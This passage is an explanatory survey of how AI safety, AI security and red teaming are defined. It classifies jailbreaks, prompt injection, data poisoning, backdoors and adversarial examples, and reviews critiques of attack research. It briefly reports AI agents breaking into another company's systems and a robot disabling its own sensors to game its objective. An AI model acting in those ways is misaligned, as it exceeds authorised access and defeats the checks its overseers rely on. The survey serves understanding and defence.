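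Qi and colleagues also distinguish between a plain request and a jailbreak. If someone asks for weapon instructions, alignment training should make the model refuse, which is safety work. A determined person will then try to trick the model, so other researchers have to protect the refusal, which is security work. Qi and colleagues note that early red teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers commonly consider, and they ask testers to state which adversary they have in mind.

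### Lin, Sun and Shroff: accident or intent

In June 2025 three computer scientists at Ohio State University proposed a simpler rule that separates the fields by intent (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025). *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's property of withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

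They illustrate the difference with a standard problem in communications. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, over a noisy line. She also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message:

*S = CRC(m)*

CRC is a common checksum formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message that arrives, *m′*, and checks whether *CRC(m′)* equals *S*. If the numbers differ, noise has probably changed something.

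For a simpler example, suppose the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. Alice orders 120 drums of chlorine, so the checksum is 3. If noise turns 120 into 170, Bob calculates 8 and knows that there is an error. But if an attacker, Eve, intercepts the order and changes it to 920, she can use the same rule to replace the 3 with a 1, and Bob accepts the false order.

To stop Eve, Alice uses a message authentication code instead. This is a number calculated from both the message and a secret key, *k*, that only she and Bob know:

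*S = MAC(m, k)*

Eve can still change the order, but without the key she can't calculate the number Bob expects to see with it. Lin and colleagues use the analogy to argue that accidents and attacks require different tools. Checksums work against noise, which doesn't adapt, but fail against someone who can recalculate them.

The analogy makes the tools look more separate than they are, because the security tool, an authentication code, would also do the safety tool's job of revealing damage from noise. AI developers cannot count on a similar overlap, since adversarial training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

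The analogy also leaves out specification errors, which are a large part of AI safety and which Lin and colleagues do count as safety problems. If Alice meant to order 12 drums and typed 120, the checksum and the authentication code will both confirm that Bob received her message correctly. In many alignment problems, the system likewise does exactly what someone specified, but the specification was wrong.

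Lin (2025), in an October talk also titled *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, presented intent as a spectrum that runs from natural failures, such as broken hardware, through design flaws and negligence to adversarial use and targeted attacks. Lin puts the first three under safety and the last two under security. He gives the example of a model that offers dangerous medical advice. If the cause is biased training data or a hallucination, it is a safety problem and the remedy is better training. If someone tricked the model into giving the same advice, it is a security problem and the remedy is to validate and filter user input.

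### The same five failures under each scheme

The schemes are easiest to compare on particular failures. Suppose that a hospital uses an AI model to read X-rays and also gives its staff a general chatbot. Five things go wrong:

- A thief copies the X-ray model's weights from a server.
- An outsider adds false diagnoses to the data that the hospital uses for training.
- An attacker exploits a bug in an AI software library to run code on the hospital's computers.
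- A user tricks the chatbot into giving instructions for making a weapon.
- A metal button leaves a bright spot on an X-ray, and the model mistakes it for disease.

A mark of the last kind, which is not part of the patient's body, is called an image artefact. The second column of the table shows where each failure falls in the earlier grid, based on whether its cause is accidental or malicious and whether the harm is done to the system or by it.

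| Failure | Place in the grid | Thacker | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Malicious cause, harm to the system | AI model security | Security (confidentiality) | Security |
| Poisoned training data | Malicious cause, harm to the system and then perhaps by it | AI model security | Security (integrity or availability) | Security |
| Code execution through a library | Malicious cause, harm to the system | AI project security | Security (conventional cyberattack) | Security |
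| Jailbreak for weapon instructions | Malicious cause, harm by the system | AI safety | Security for the broken guardrail, safety for any resulting injury | Security (may lead to a safety failure) |
| Misdiagnosis from an image artefact | Accidental cause, harm by the system | No clear place | Safety | Safety |

All three schemes put the theft of the weights under security. An attacker caused the theft and it harmed the system, so sorting by cause or by harm gives the same result. Thacker only adds a more specific name. Qi and colleagues point out that the thief could steal the weights without any AI technique, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

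Code execution is also an attack that harms the system. Qi and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, whose function for loading saved models can run code hidden in the file. They treat this as a conventional cyberattack that AI security also has to cover, while Thacker makes it a category of its own. Both views lead to the same label, but employers who follow them might advertise different jobs, since a specialist in PyTorch's code may know little about poisoning or jailbreaks.

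The poisoned data example can fall into two cells of the grid, because the attacker first damages the hospital's model and the model may then harm a patient with a wrong diagnosis. Qi and colleagues call the poisoning a security failure and the injury a safety failure. Lin and colleagues likewise call an attacker's hijacking of a self-driving car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. Calling the crash a safety failure fits awkwardly with their definition of safety, which covers only unintended harm, because the hijacker may have intended the crash.

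The three schemes classify the jailbreak differently. Its cause is malicious and the harm falls on people outside the system, as with the sabotaged train brakes. Lin and colleagues classify it as security because of its cause, though they add that such an attack can affect users' safety. Thacker classifies it as safety because of the text the chatbot produces, and gives bomb instructions as one example. Qi and colleagues divide the case into two steps. The user first damages the guardrail, which is part of the system, and the resulting text may later help someone injure other people.

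The misdiagnosis should be the simplest case, since it is an accident that harms someone outside the system. Lin and colleagues use a misread X-ray as an example of a safety issue, and it fits under what Qi and colleagues call robustness to distribution shift, the ability to cope with inputs unlike the training data. Thacker's scheme has no obvious place for it. One could stretch "saying harmful things" to include a wrong diagnosis, and the word "trust" in his label might support that reading, but all his examples concern dangerous or offensive content. His categories describe what worried people about chatbots in 2023, and an X-ray model can fail badly in ways that chatbots don't.

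It is unclear which field covers the remaining cell of the grid, accidental harm to the system. Suppose a flood destroys the server that holds the only copy of the X-ray model. Qi and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors and safety as protection of the outside world, so the flood falls under neither. Lin and colleagues' written definition of safety also excludes the flood, because it covers only harm that the AI system causes, but on their spectrum broken hardware is a safety matter. A traditional security specialist would call the flood a security matter, as with the railway's ticketing computers.

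### Prompt injection, misuse and unexploited bugs

Lin and colleagues set out to clear up confusion between terms, but they use "prompt injection" loosely. Their main example of deliberate misuse is an attacker who uses prompt injection to bypass a language model's safety filters and make it write malicious code or disinformation. Many security specialists would call this a jailbreak. The paper they cite for the example is about indirect prompt injection.

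The two attacks require different remedies. The wholesaler could limit the damage from instructions hidden in an email by reducing the assistant's permissions. That would not help against an employee who wants bomb instructions, because the assistant can provide them just by writing text. Lin listed jailbreaking and prompt injection separately in the October talk.

Misuse is harder to classify by intent, and Lin and colleagues put it on both sides of the boundary. Their safety example is a user who relies on wrong medical advice that a model gives because of gaps in its training data. On the security side, someone deliberately exploits the model. The word "misuse" covers very different conduct, since the user with the medical question did nothing malicious. Qi and colleagues call a similar problem overreliance, and cite lawyers who submitted court papers with cases that ChatGPT had invented.

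There is also a kind of misuse that fits neither definition well. For example, someone with bad intentions may ask a model in plain words for malicious code, and the model may write it. Under a rule based on intent, this is a security problem. But nobody attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so the definition of AI security does not seem to apply. Lin and colleagues seem to place such requests in both categories. Their summary of chatbot risks lists avoiding inherently harmful instructions as a safety task, and preventing intentional misuse to generate malicious code as a security task. A developer could not tell from this which of its teams should handle the request.

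Intent is hard to use as a boundary partly because several people's intentions are involved. When a user gets a model to write malicious code, the user intended that result but the developer did not, and a third person may have built the part that failed. A rule based on intent has to specify whose intent counts. It also has to deal with people who provoke a model out of curiosity, which Qi and colleagues describe as a grey area between adversarial and ordinary use.

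Software bugs raise the same question before any attack has happened. Lin and colleagues list bugs among the non-malicious failures that safety covers, and say that a security problem requires an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The programmer who wrote the faulty library in the hospital example made an honest mistake, so by their description of safety the bug is a safety problem until an attacker exploits it. But a security team would want to find it before then. A workable reading is that security covers any weakness an adversary could exploit, whether or not one has, so classifying a bug requires imagining an attacker rather than establishing anyone's actual intent.

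Qi and colleagues have a smaller inconsistency in how they classify jailbreaks. To make the contrast between safety and security clear, they deliberately kept their lists of safety and security problems from overlapping. Jailbreaks appear on the security list as attacks on integrity. But an extended version of the safety list includes preventing jailbreaks as part of keeping a model reliable when conditions change. This damages their scheme less than it would damage one that required a single label for each problem, because they expect many problems to involve both fields.

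### Later schemes and uptake

Two technology companies published their own schemes at the end of 2025. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which sets out NVIDIA's approach, defined safety as preventing undesirable behaviour that could harm users or organisations, such as bias or hallucination. It defined security as dealing with adversarial threats and misuse, and treated "application security" as another name for it, whereas Thacker had treated application security as only one part of the field. Placing misuse under security alone is clearer than placing it under both headings, but the framework then blurs the distinction by examining security "through the lens of user safety".

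*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. Accountability is an unusual addition, included because agents increasingly act with a person's permissions and someone has to be able to trace and control what the agents do. The report's definition of AI safety covers ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values.

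Chang and colleagues then combine the two fields in one catalogue, which lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. They argue that attackers combine the two kinds of problem, for example by getting past a content filter and extracting confidential training data in the same attack. They also shorten the name of the whole catalogue, including the part about harmful content, to "AI Security Framework", which in practice is close to Thacker's use of "AI security" for everything. Their term "direct prompt injection" includes bypassing a model's safety constraints, so the same usage in Lin and colleagues was not an isolated slip.

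A catalogue like this suits a company that sells products to deal with everything in it. Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists, on seven points, and only theirs receives a "yes" on all seven. They chose the points themselves, so the result is better evidence of what Cisco wanted to include than of which framework is best.

Some researchers have adopted a definition without organising their work around it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, takes its definitions of safety and security from Lin and colleagues. But it discusses safety together with robustness, and security together with privacy, because each pair shares defences. For example, security and privacy both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring. The survey presents this grouping as a complement to the distinction based on intent.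 It also suggests that intent may be less useful for choosing defences than for classifying incidents.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) suggests a reason for this. It studies rules that software can enforce on an agent, and observes that the same rule can be a safety requirement or a security requirement, depending on which risk one has in mind. For example, the wholesaler's rule that a person must approve attachments stops an attacker from extracting the price list and the assistant from sending it to the wrong customer by mistake. The researchers therefore did not use definitions of safety and security to decide which rules to study.

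Other writers have moved the boundaries. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) allows security analysts to do threat modelling as part of a larger assessment of safety risks. This reverses the order in Thacker's scheme, although it concerns methods of analysis, not the names of fields. Zhao applies the direction-of-harm distinction to Chinese terminology, and proposes replacing the ambiguous *anquan* with *anquanxing* for safety and *anbaoxing* for security.

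Eric Rescorla's working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (July 2026) separates three problems. AI systems can misbehave when nobody is attacking them, attackers can construct inputs that make a system do what they want, and attackers can use AI directly to produce dangerous or misleading material. A plain request for malicious code belongs to the third problem, so nobody has to decide whether the model suffered an accident or an attack. A jailbreak for weapon instructions would still involve the second and third problems, because the attacker both manipulates the model and uses what it produces.

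Recent writers also disagree with the earlier schemes about who can be an adversary. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries: hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), a post by a specialist in adversarial machine learning, defines security as the case where an outside actor, "human or AI", tries to manipulate a model. The post defines safety as the case where a model harms people around it, intentionally or not. A model that deliberately hurt someone would therefore be a safety problem, whereas a rule that assigns every intentional harm to security would classify it as a security problem.

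For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held a workshop to rank the most useful work in AI security. Participants ranked threat models for "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs it, fifth for cost-effectiveness. None of the three earlier schemes gives such an attack as an example of a security problem. The case is no longer only hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 without a human attacker directing them.

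The second priority on the same list was specifications for high-quality red teaming of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure, calibrated to particular adversaries. This is much closer to what the wholesaler's red team did than to Thacker's 2023 definition, under which red teamers tested models for harmful output. Some of the participants' priorities may reflect commercial interests. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and would benefit if others followed the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Harmonised terminology was also a priority, but participants did not consider it one of the ten most important.

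## How "AI safety" came to include attacks, offensive content and catastrophe

The meaning of "AI safety" had changed by the time Thacker, Qi and Lin proposed their definitions between 2023 and 2025. In 2016 an influential research agenda used the term for accidents. In 2026 an international report on AI safety gave about twice as many pages to malicious use as to malfunctions.

### Accidents in 2016

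*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It notes that reducing the risk of such accidents was often called "AI safety" in public discussions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, using examples of an office-cleaning robot that nobody is attacking. If the designer specifies the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. It may also disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, an example that Qi and colleagues later borrowed. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object. A robot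 with the right objective may also learn badly, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet or using harsh factory cleaning methods in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions security near the end, in a list of related problems that includes privacy, fairness and abuse. A footnote distinguishes security, which concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, from abuse, which concerns attacks by a system the criminal controls, such as a "smart hacker" trained to break into websites. Amodei and colleagues supported research on both but did not count either as an accident.

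"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions offensive text once, as an error that a language model might make on unfamiliar material, much as a medical model might give a confident wrong diagnosis. The paper sets catastrophe aside. Public debate about accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, and the paper argues that it is more productive to study practical problems with existing methods. The association between AI safety and catastrophe is therefore older than the paper.

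Usage was still unsettled four years later. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) notes that safety was not well defined and that people often discussed it as a problem of accidents. But it describes the safety and security of AI systems, taken together, as the main research area of AI safety.

### Attacks in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made security part of the field. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. The paper defines machine learning safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. The definition does not mention accidents or attackers, and without that emphasis it would cover almost any useful research.

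Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into four problems:

- **Robustness:** building models that withstand adversaries and unusual events.
- **Monitoring:** detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour.
- **Alignment:** building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning against wider risks to how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

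AI safety now includes both kinds of crime from the 2016 footnote. Robustness covers intruders who change their behaviour to evade a detector. Monitoring covers the use of models for weapons research or social manipulation, as well as backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model. For example, a backdoor could make a face recognition system admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

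Hendrycks and colleagues give a technical reason for studying attacks and accidents together. They suggest that a system that withstands the worst inputs an attacker can find may also cope better with rare accidents. The evidence is mixed, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's findings and the drawbacks of adversarial training show.

### Malicious use in government reports

Governments adopted a wide meaning of "AI safety" at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023. Their joint declaration counted misuse and cybersecurity among the "particular safety risks" from the most advanced AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The summit led to the International AI Safety Report series, which independent experts write with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

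The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defined risk as safety engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. Its list of risks began with malicious use, which fits that definition awkwardly because attackers' choices are hard to express as a probability. The report acknowledged that some of the malicious uses it discussed might not yet be serious risks.

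The 2025 edition grouped risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic group included privacy, copyright infringement and market concentration, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a safety engineering response to it.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope in 2026 to risks that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They kept the same three groups of risks. In the chapter on risks, malicious use takes up about 26 pages and malfunctions about 13. The report still covers effects on the labour market, so its subject includes job losses caused by systems that work as intended.

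The glossary also departs from safety engineering by defining a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Engineers use the word for a dangerous state of a system, so a burglar's preparations would count as a hazard only under the glossary's definition. The glossary describes adversarial training, a defence against attackers, as a way to make models "more reliable".

Lin and colleagues suggest that the gravity of the worst scenarios helped to give "safety" its prominence and wide scope in international reports. Someone who worries about an AI-assisted pandemic has little reason to exclude it from safety just because a terrorist started it. This explanation fits copyright and unemployment less well. They were probably included partly because governments needed one heading for many concerns. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, calls AI safety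 an umbrella term and cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to nuclear threats.

Recent agendas still include security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, covers secure systems, secure facilities for testing models and the risk of losing control of AI. Its subtitle refers to a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" but does not use the word "safe".

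### Offensive content

A separate use of "safety" came from social media and video companies, which called the work of dealing with pornography, racism and similar material "trust and safety" or "community safety". A chatbot can produce the same kinds of material itself, so companies already had a name for the work of deciding what their chatbots should refuse to write.

This usage is common in industry. Thacker's label "AI safety (trust and bias)" reflects it, and NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* lists content safety among its examples of safety problems. Britain's Minister for AI and Online Safety wrote a foreword to the 2026 international report.

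The two meanings require different tests. Suppose the pool wholesaler's assistant tells a customer to store acid beside chlorine. The answer is polite and a content moderator wouldn't remove it, but following it could injure somebody. Another assistant might give correct storage advice but swear at customers. If a vendor reports only that its product "passed safety testing", the wholesaler can't tell which of these failures the vendor looked for.

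Because of this confusion, some people worried about catastrophe have wanted to stop using the word "safety", and have discussed "security" as one replacement. The objection is that "security" suggests outside attackers, while people worried about catastrophe mostly fear the AI system itself. Supporters reply that a capable enough system with the wrong goals would behave much like an adversary.

### Adversarial examples

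Researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, were a security problem. Much of the interest in them began when Szegedy and others very slightly changed the pixels of photographs that an image recognition model had labelled correctly. People typically couldn't see the difference, but the model gave the altered photographs different labels.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite about 70 papers that treat resistance to such changes as an improvement in security. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed give the attacker the same task. Take a photograph *x* with the correct label *y*. The attacker may add a change, *δ*, whose size must stay within a limit, *ε*. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the attacker tries to make it as large as possible:

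*choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ no greater than ε*

One way to measure the size of an attacker's change to an image is by the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit (*ε*) of 0.03 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to 0.03. Researchers repeat the attack on many photographs and report how often the model makes a mistake.

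The worst possible change to an input is hard to compute, so researchers test defences against the worst one they can find. A weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and others re-examined 18 proposed defences and showed that they were less robust than their inventors had reported.

There were good reasons to see these inputs as attacks. Researchers had studied spam filters and malware detectors for years, and a spammer profits when a filter misclassifies spam. But Szegedy's work had no security purpose. It showed that image recognition models process pictures differently from people, which suggested that they might also fail without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite Rosenfeld's finding that moving one object in the background of a picture can make a model miss or mislabel other objects, a failure that a car maker would need to fix even if nobody attacked its cars.

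### Gilmer's missing attacker

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton argued that most papers on defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They treated the problem as one of security and asked what real attackers would want and what inputs those attackers could submit to the model.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
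| A given input with a change nobody can see | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't arouse suspicion | A banned person wears a disguise that fools both the cameras and the guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | A spammer writes an advertisement that the filter accepts |
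| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's customers don't mind a cropped picture, so he has no reason to keep his changes invisible. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack is often more useful, but they found no product where an attacker's changes had to be completely invisible.

Their best-known example is a stop sign. Many papers described an attacker who makes tiny changes to a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes expertise and may not work on a real car. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise, and the car then can't read the sign at all. Wind also knocks signs over, so designers already have to make cars that cope with missing ones. Cars therefore need much the same protection against the realistic form of this attack as against an accident.

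An attacker can even succeed without changing the input, by submitting ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence against tiny changes raises a model's error rate on ordinary photographs from 1% to 5%, the attacker can expect a mistake after about 20 attempts instead of 100. Many published defences did increase ordinary errors, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that, without a clear account of the attacker, one should assume such an increase makes a system less secure.

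They also tested the best available defence for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break it under the usual rules, which limit the size of changes to an image. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed the background around each digit, leaving the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused the model to make a mistake, after a median of six attempts.

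One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of the argument and explained why in the same paper. He thought that the number of errors mattered less for security than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. He also wanted designers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If *q* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, then:

*expected error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error under attack*

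For one defended model, the defence was worth the loss in ordinary accuracy only if *q* was at least 7.1%. But *q* may rise if attackers learn that a company has left its model undefended because attacks are rare.

Goodfellow also defended research on tiny changes as basic science that might later help security. He and others had proposed the task as a simple problem whose solutions might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over. This supports Gilmer's criticism of the security claims, but not the view that the research was worthless.

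Hendrycks and colleagues later adopted much of the criticism. They asked researchers to study visible and unforeseen attacks, and pointed out that a malicious program can evade a detector without resembling a harmless one. But they kept adversarial examples in their safety agenda and didn't require researchers to show that a particular attacker exists.

### Two American funding programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) programme excluded research on adversaries and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme funded it, but such research can look much like research that doesn't involve adversaries.

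Suppose one team wants a car to recognise stop signs behind branches, and another wants it to recognise signs that vandals have covered with stickers. Both might train the model on pictures of partly hidden signs and write nearly the same code, but the first project would suit the NSF programme and the second the DARPA one. The division makes more sense for evaluation, because the first team can photograph a representative sample of branches, while the second has to assume that vandals will look for whatever sticker works best.

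The definitions of safety discussed at an NSF workshop covered adversaries, although the programme excluded them. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) groups these definitions into safety with respect to the state of the system, to adversaries and to people. A rule that a car never exceeds the speed limit, for example, concerns the state of the system. Safety with respect to people includes whether they perceive the system as safe and can understand its behaviour. A funder can exclude adversaries from a programme to divide the work between agencies and still regard resistance to them as a kind of safety.

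### The safety engineers' objection

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares current usage of "safety" with that of the older discipline. Its baseline definition of safety is being free from, or not causing, unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mainly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological injury.

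"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to less severe ones. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. People now also use it for the behaviour of adults at work, which is horizontal creep, and for single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep.

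Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has widened both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. The new kinds include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The less severe harm includes harm to mood and emotional wellbeing. They cite researchers who want safety tests to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because these may affect mental wellbeing. They attribute much of the widening to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike an aircraft's control system, can hold intimate conversations with millions of people.

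Their list of things that safety has gradually come to include does not mention attacks. Their baseline concerns the harm, whatever its cause, so sabotage that injures passengers was already a safety matter. By this standard, adding attacks to AI safety in 2021 widened the 2016 definition but not necessarily the concept.

Existential risk is harder to call new, because death is the clearest example of harm in the baseline and one could call extinction a larger version of an old concern. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers other losses, such as the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. This supports calling those losses new more than it supports calling mass death new. Their comparison is also weaker evidence of change over time than the word "creep" suggests, because they partly compare safety in general with AI safety, as they acknowledge in a footnote,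 and because people already associated AI accidents with superintelligence before 2016.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall. One benefit is that risk assessments can cover more of the ways AI hurts people, and how those harms interact. Another is that safety cases have to be more specific. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean many things, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

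Defining AI safety so broadly has overloaded the field. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the broad scope to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination as well. Disputes over scope have also divided researchers, some of whom don't want their work on reliable systems associated with movements concerned about extinction.

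Another problem is "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. If a developer's safety score includes questions about medicine and law, a more knowledgeable model will score higher even if the developer has done nothing to prevent dangerous behaviour.

Other objections concern what safety assessments examine. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that reliability and safety are related but different. An assistant is reliable but dangerous if it gives every customer the same wrong storage advice. A train that often fails to start is unreliable, but it may not hurt anyone.

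Coleman and colleagues take their definition of safety, the reduction or eradication of harm, from Heidy Khlaaf's 2023 publication on assessing AI risks. Defining safety by harm helps distinguish system safety from alignment and security. If a warehouse manager tells the assistant to plan a layout with acid beside chlorine and it complies, it has done what its user intended but created a danger. If a thief copies the assistant's weights, security has failed, but the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed and nobody has been injured. Alignment and security can contribute to safety, but neither is enough to establish it.

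### The case for a wide meaning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared the 2016 categories with real failures and concluded that they left out too much. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

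Investigators reached a similar conclusion about a Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016, when his car failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. He could have overridden the car, but he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits. A researcher who studied only whether the override worked would have missed both problems.

Raji and Dobbe's third case is IBM's Watson system for recommending cancer treatment, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept its developers from getting patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but so few cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough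 to use it on patients. The case is good evidence that developers chose poor data, but weaker evidence of a safety failure, since the doctors' caution prevented harm.

These cases are better evidence for studying more of the system than for counting more kinds of harm as safety problems. The victims of the two crashes suffered the kind of harm that safety engineers have always tried to prevent, and engineers also study operators and company culture. Raji and Dobbe need a different argument for including the low pay of data labelers or the energy used in training. They argue that designers' intentions are not always benevolent and that powerful companies may harm people who had no say in the design. That is a reason for somebody to investigate those harms, but it doesn't settle whether to call them safety problems.

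Others defend the wider list. Fearnley and Habli quote Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who wrote in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government that year for an expansive definition because AI was causing many kinds of harm. A narrow definition could have excluded those harms from the money and political attention that governments were about to give "AI safety".

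Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the older discipline should set the limits of AI safety. They expect software safety methods to fail on machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical equipment did not carry over to the new problems of software. This argument supports developing new methods, but it doesn't establish which harms those methods should prevent.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that the focus on existential risk has "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering work on robust and reliable AI, in a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote. If they are right, "AI safety" can come to cover more kinds of harm even as people who use the term focus more narrowly on existential risk. For example, a funder could include hospital errors in its definition and still spend nearly all its money on superintelligence.

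## The 2023 US definition of AI red teaming and the practices it covered

The meanings of "red teaming" and "AI safety" widened during the same years. The US government wrote a broad definition of red teaming into *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order mentions red teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

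### What the order defined and left open

The order defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. Under this definition, dedicated teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks from misuse.

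The words "often" and "most often" make much of the definition optional. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the definition extends beyond security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. All four of the pool wholesaler's teams could therefore have called their work AI red teaming, even the safety team when it checked the assistant's answers to 1,000 ordinary customer questions against a chemist's.

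The scope of the term mattered because the order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to security or public health to give the government the results of their red-team tests. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, warned that companies could not be sure which models the government would include. Companies could also have read the definition of red teaming differently, and one that counted every structured search for flaws would have had far more to report than one that counted only simulated attacks.

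Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University point out that the definition also does not specify which risks red teaming should catch, who besides the developer should take part, how testers should report their findings, or whether red teaming is enough without other tests. They ask whether a regulator could build requirements on the term, or whether it describes "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". The order told the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to write guidelines, so some of the missing detail could have come later.

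The government has since rescinded the order, according to an updated version of *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). A new order of 23 January 2025, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave officials 180 days to write a different plan for AI.

In March 2026, after the order had ended, NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still included the first sentence of the definition. The entry omits the rest, so it does not mention adversaries, harmful output or misuse.

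### From war games to language models

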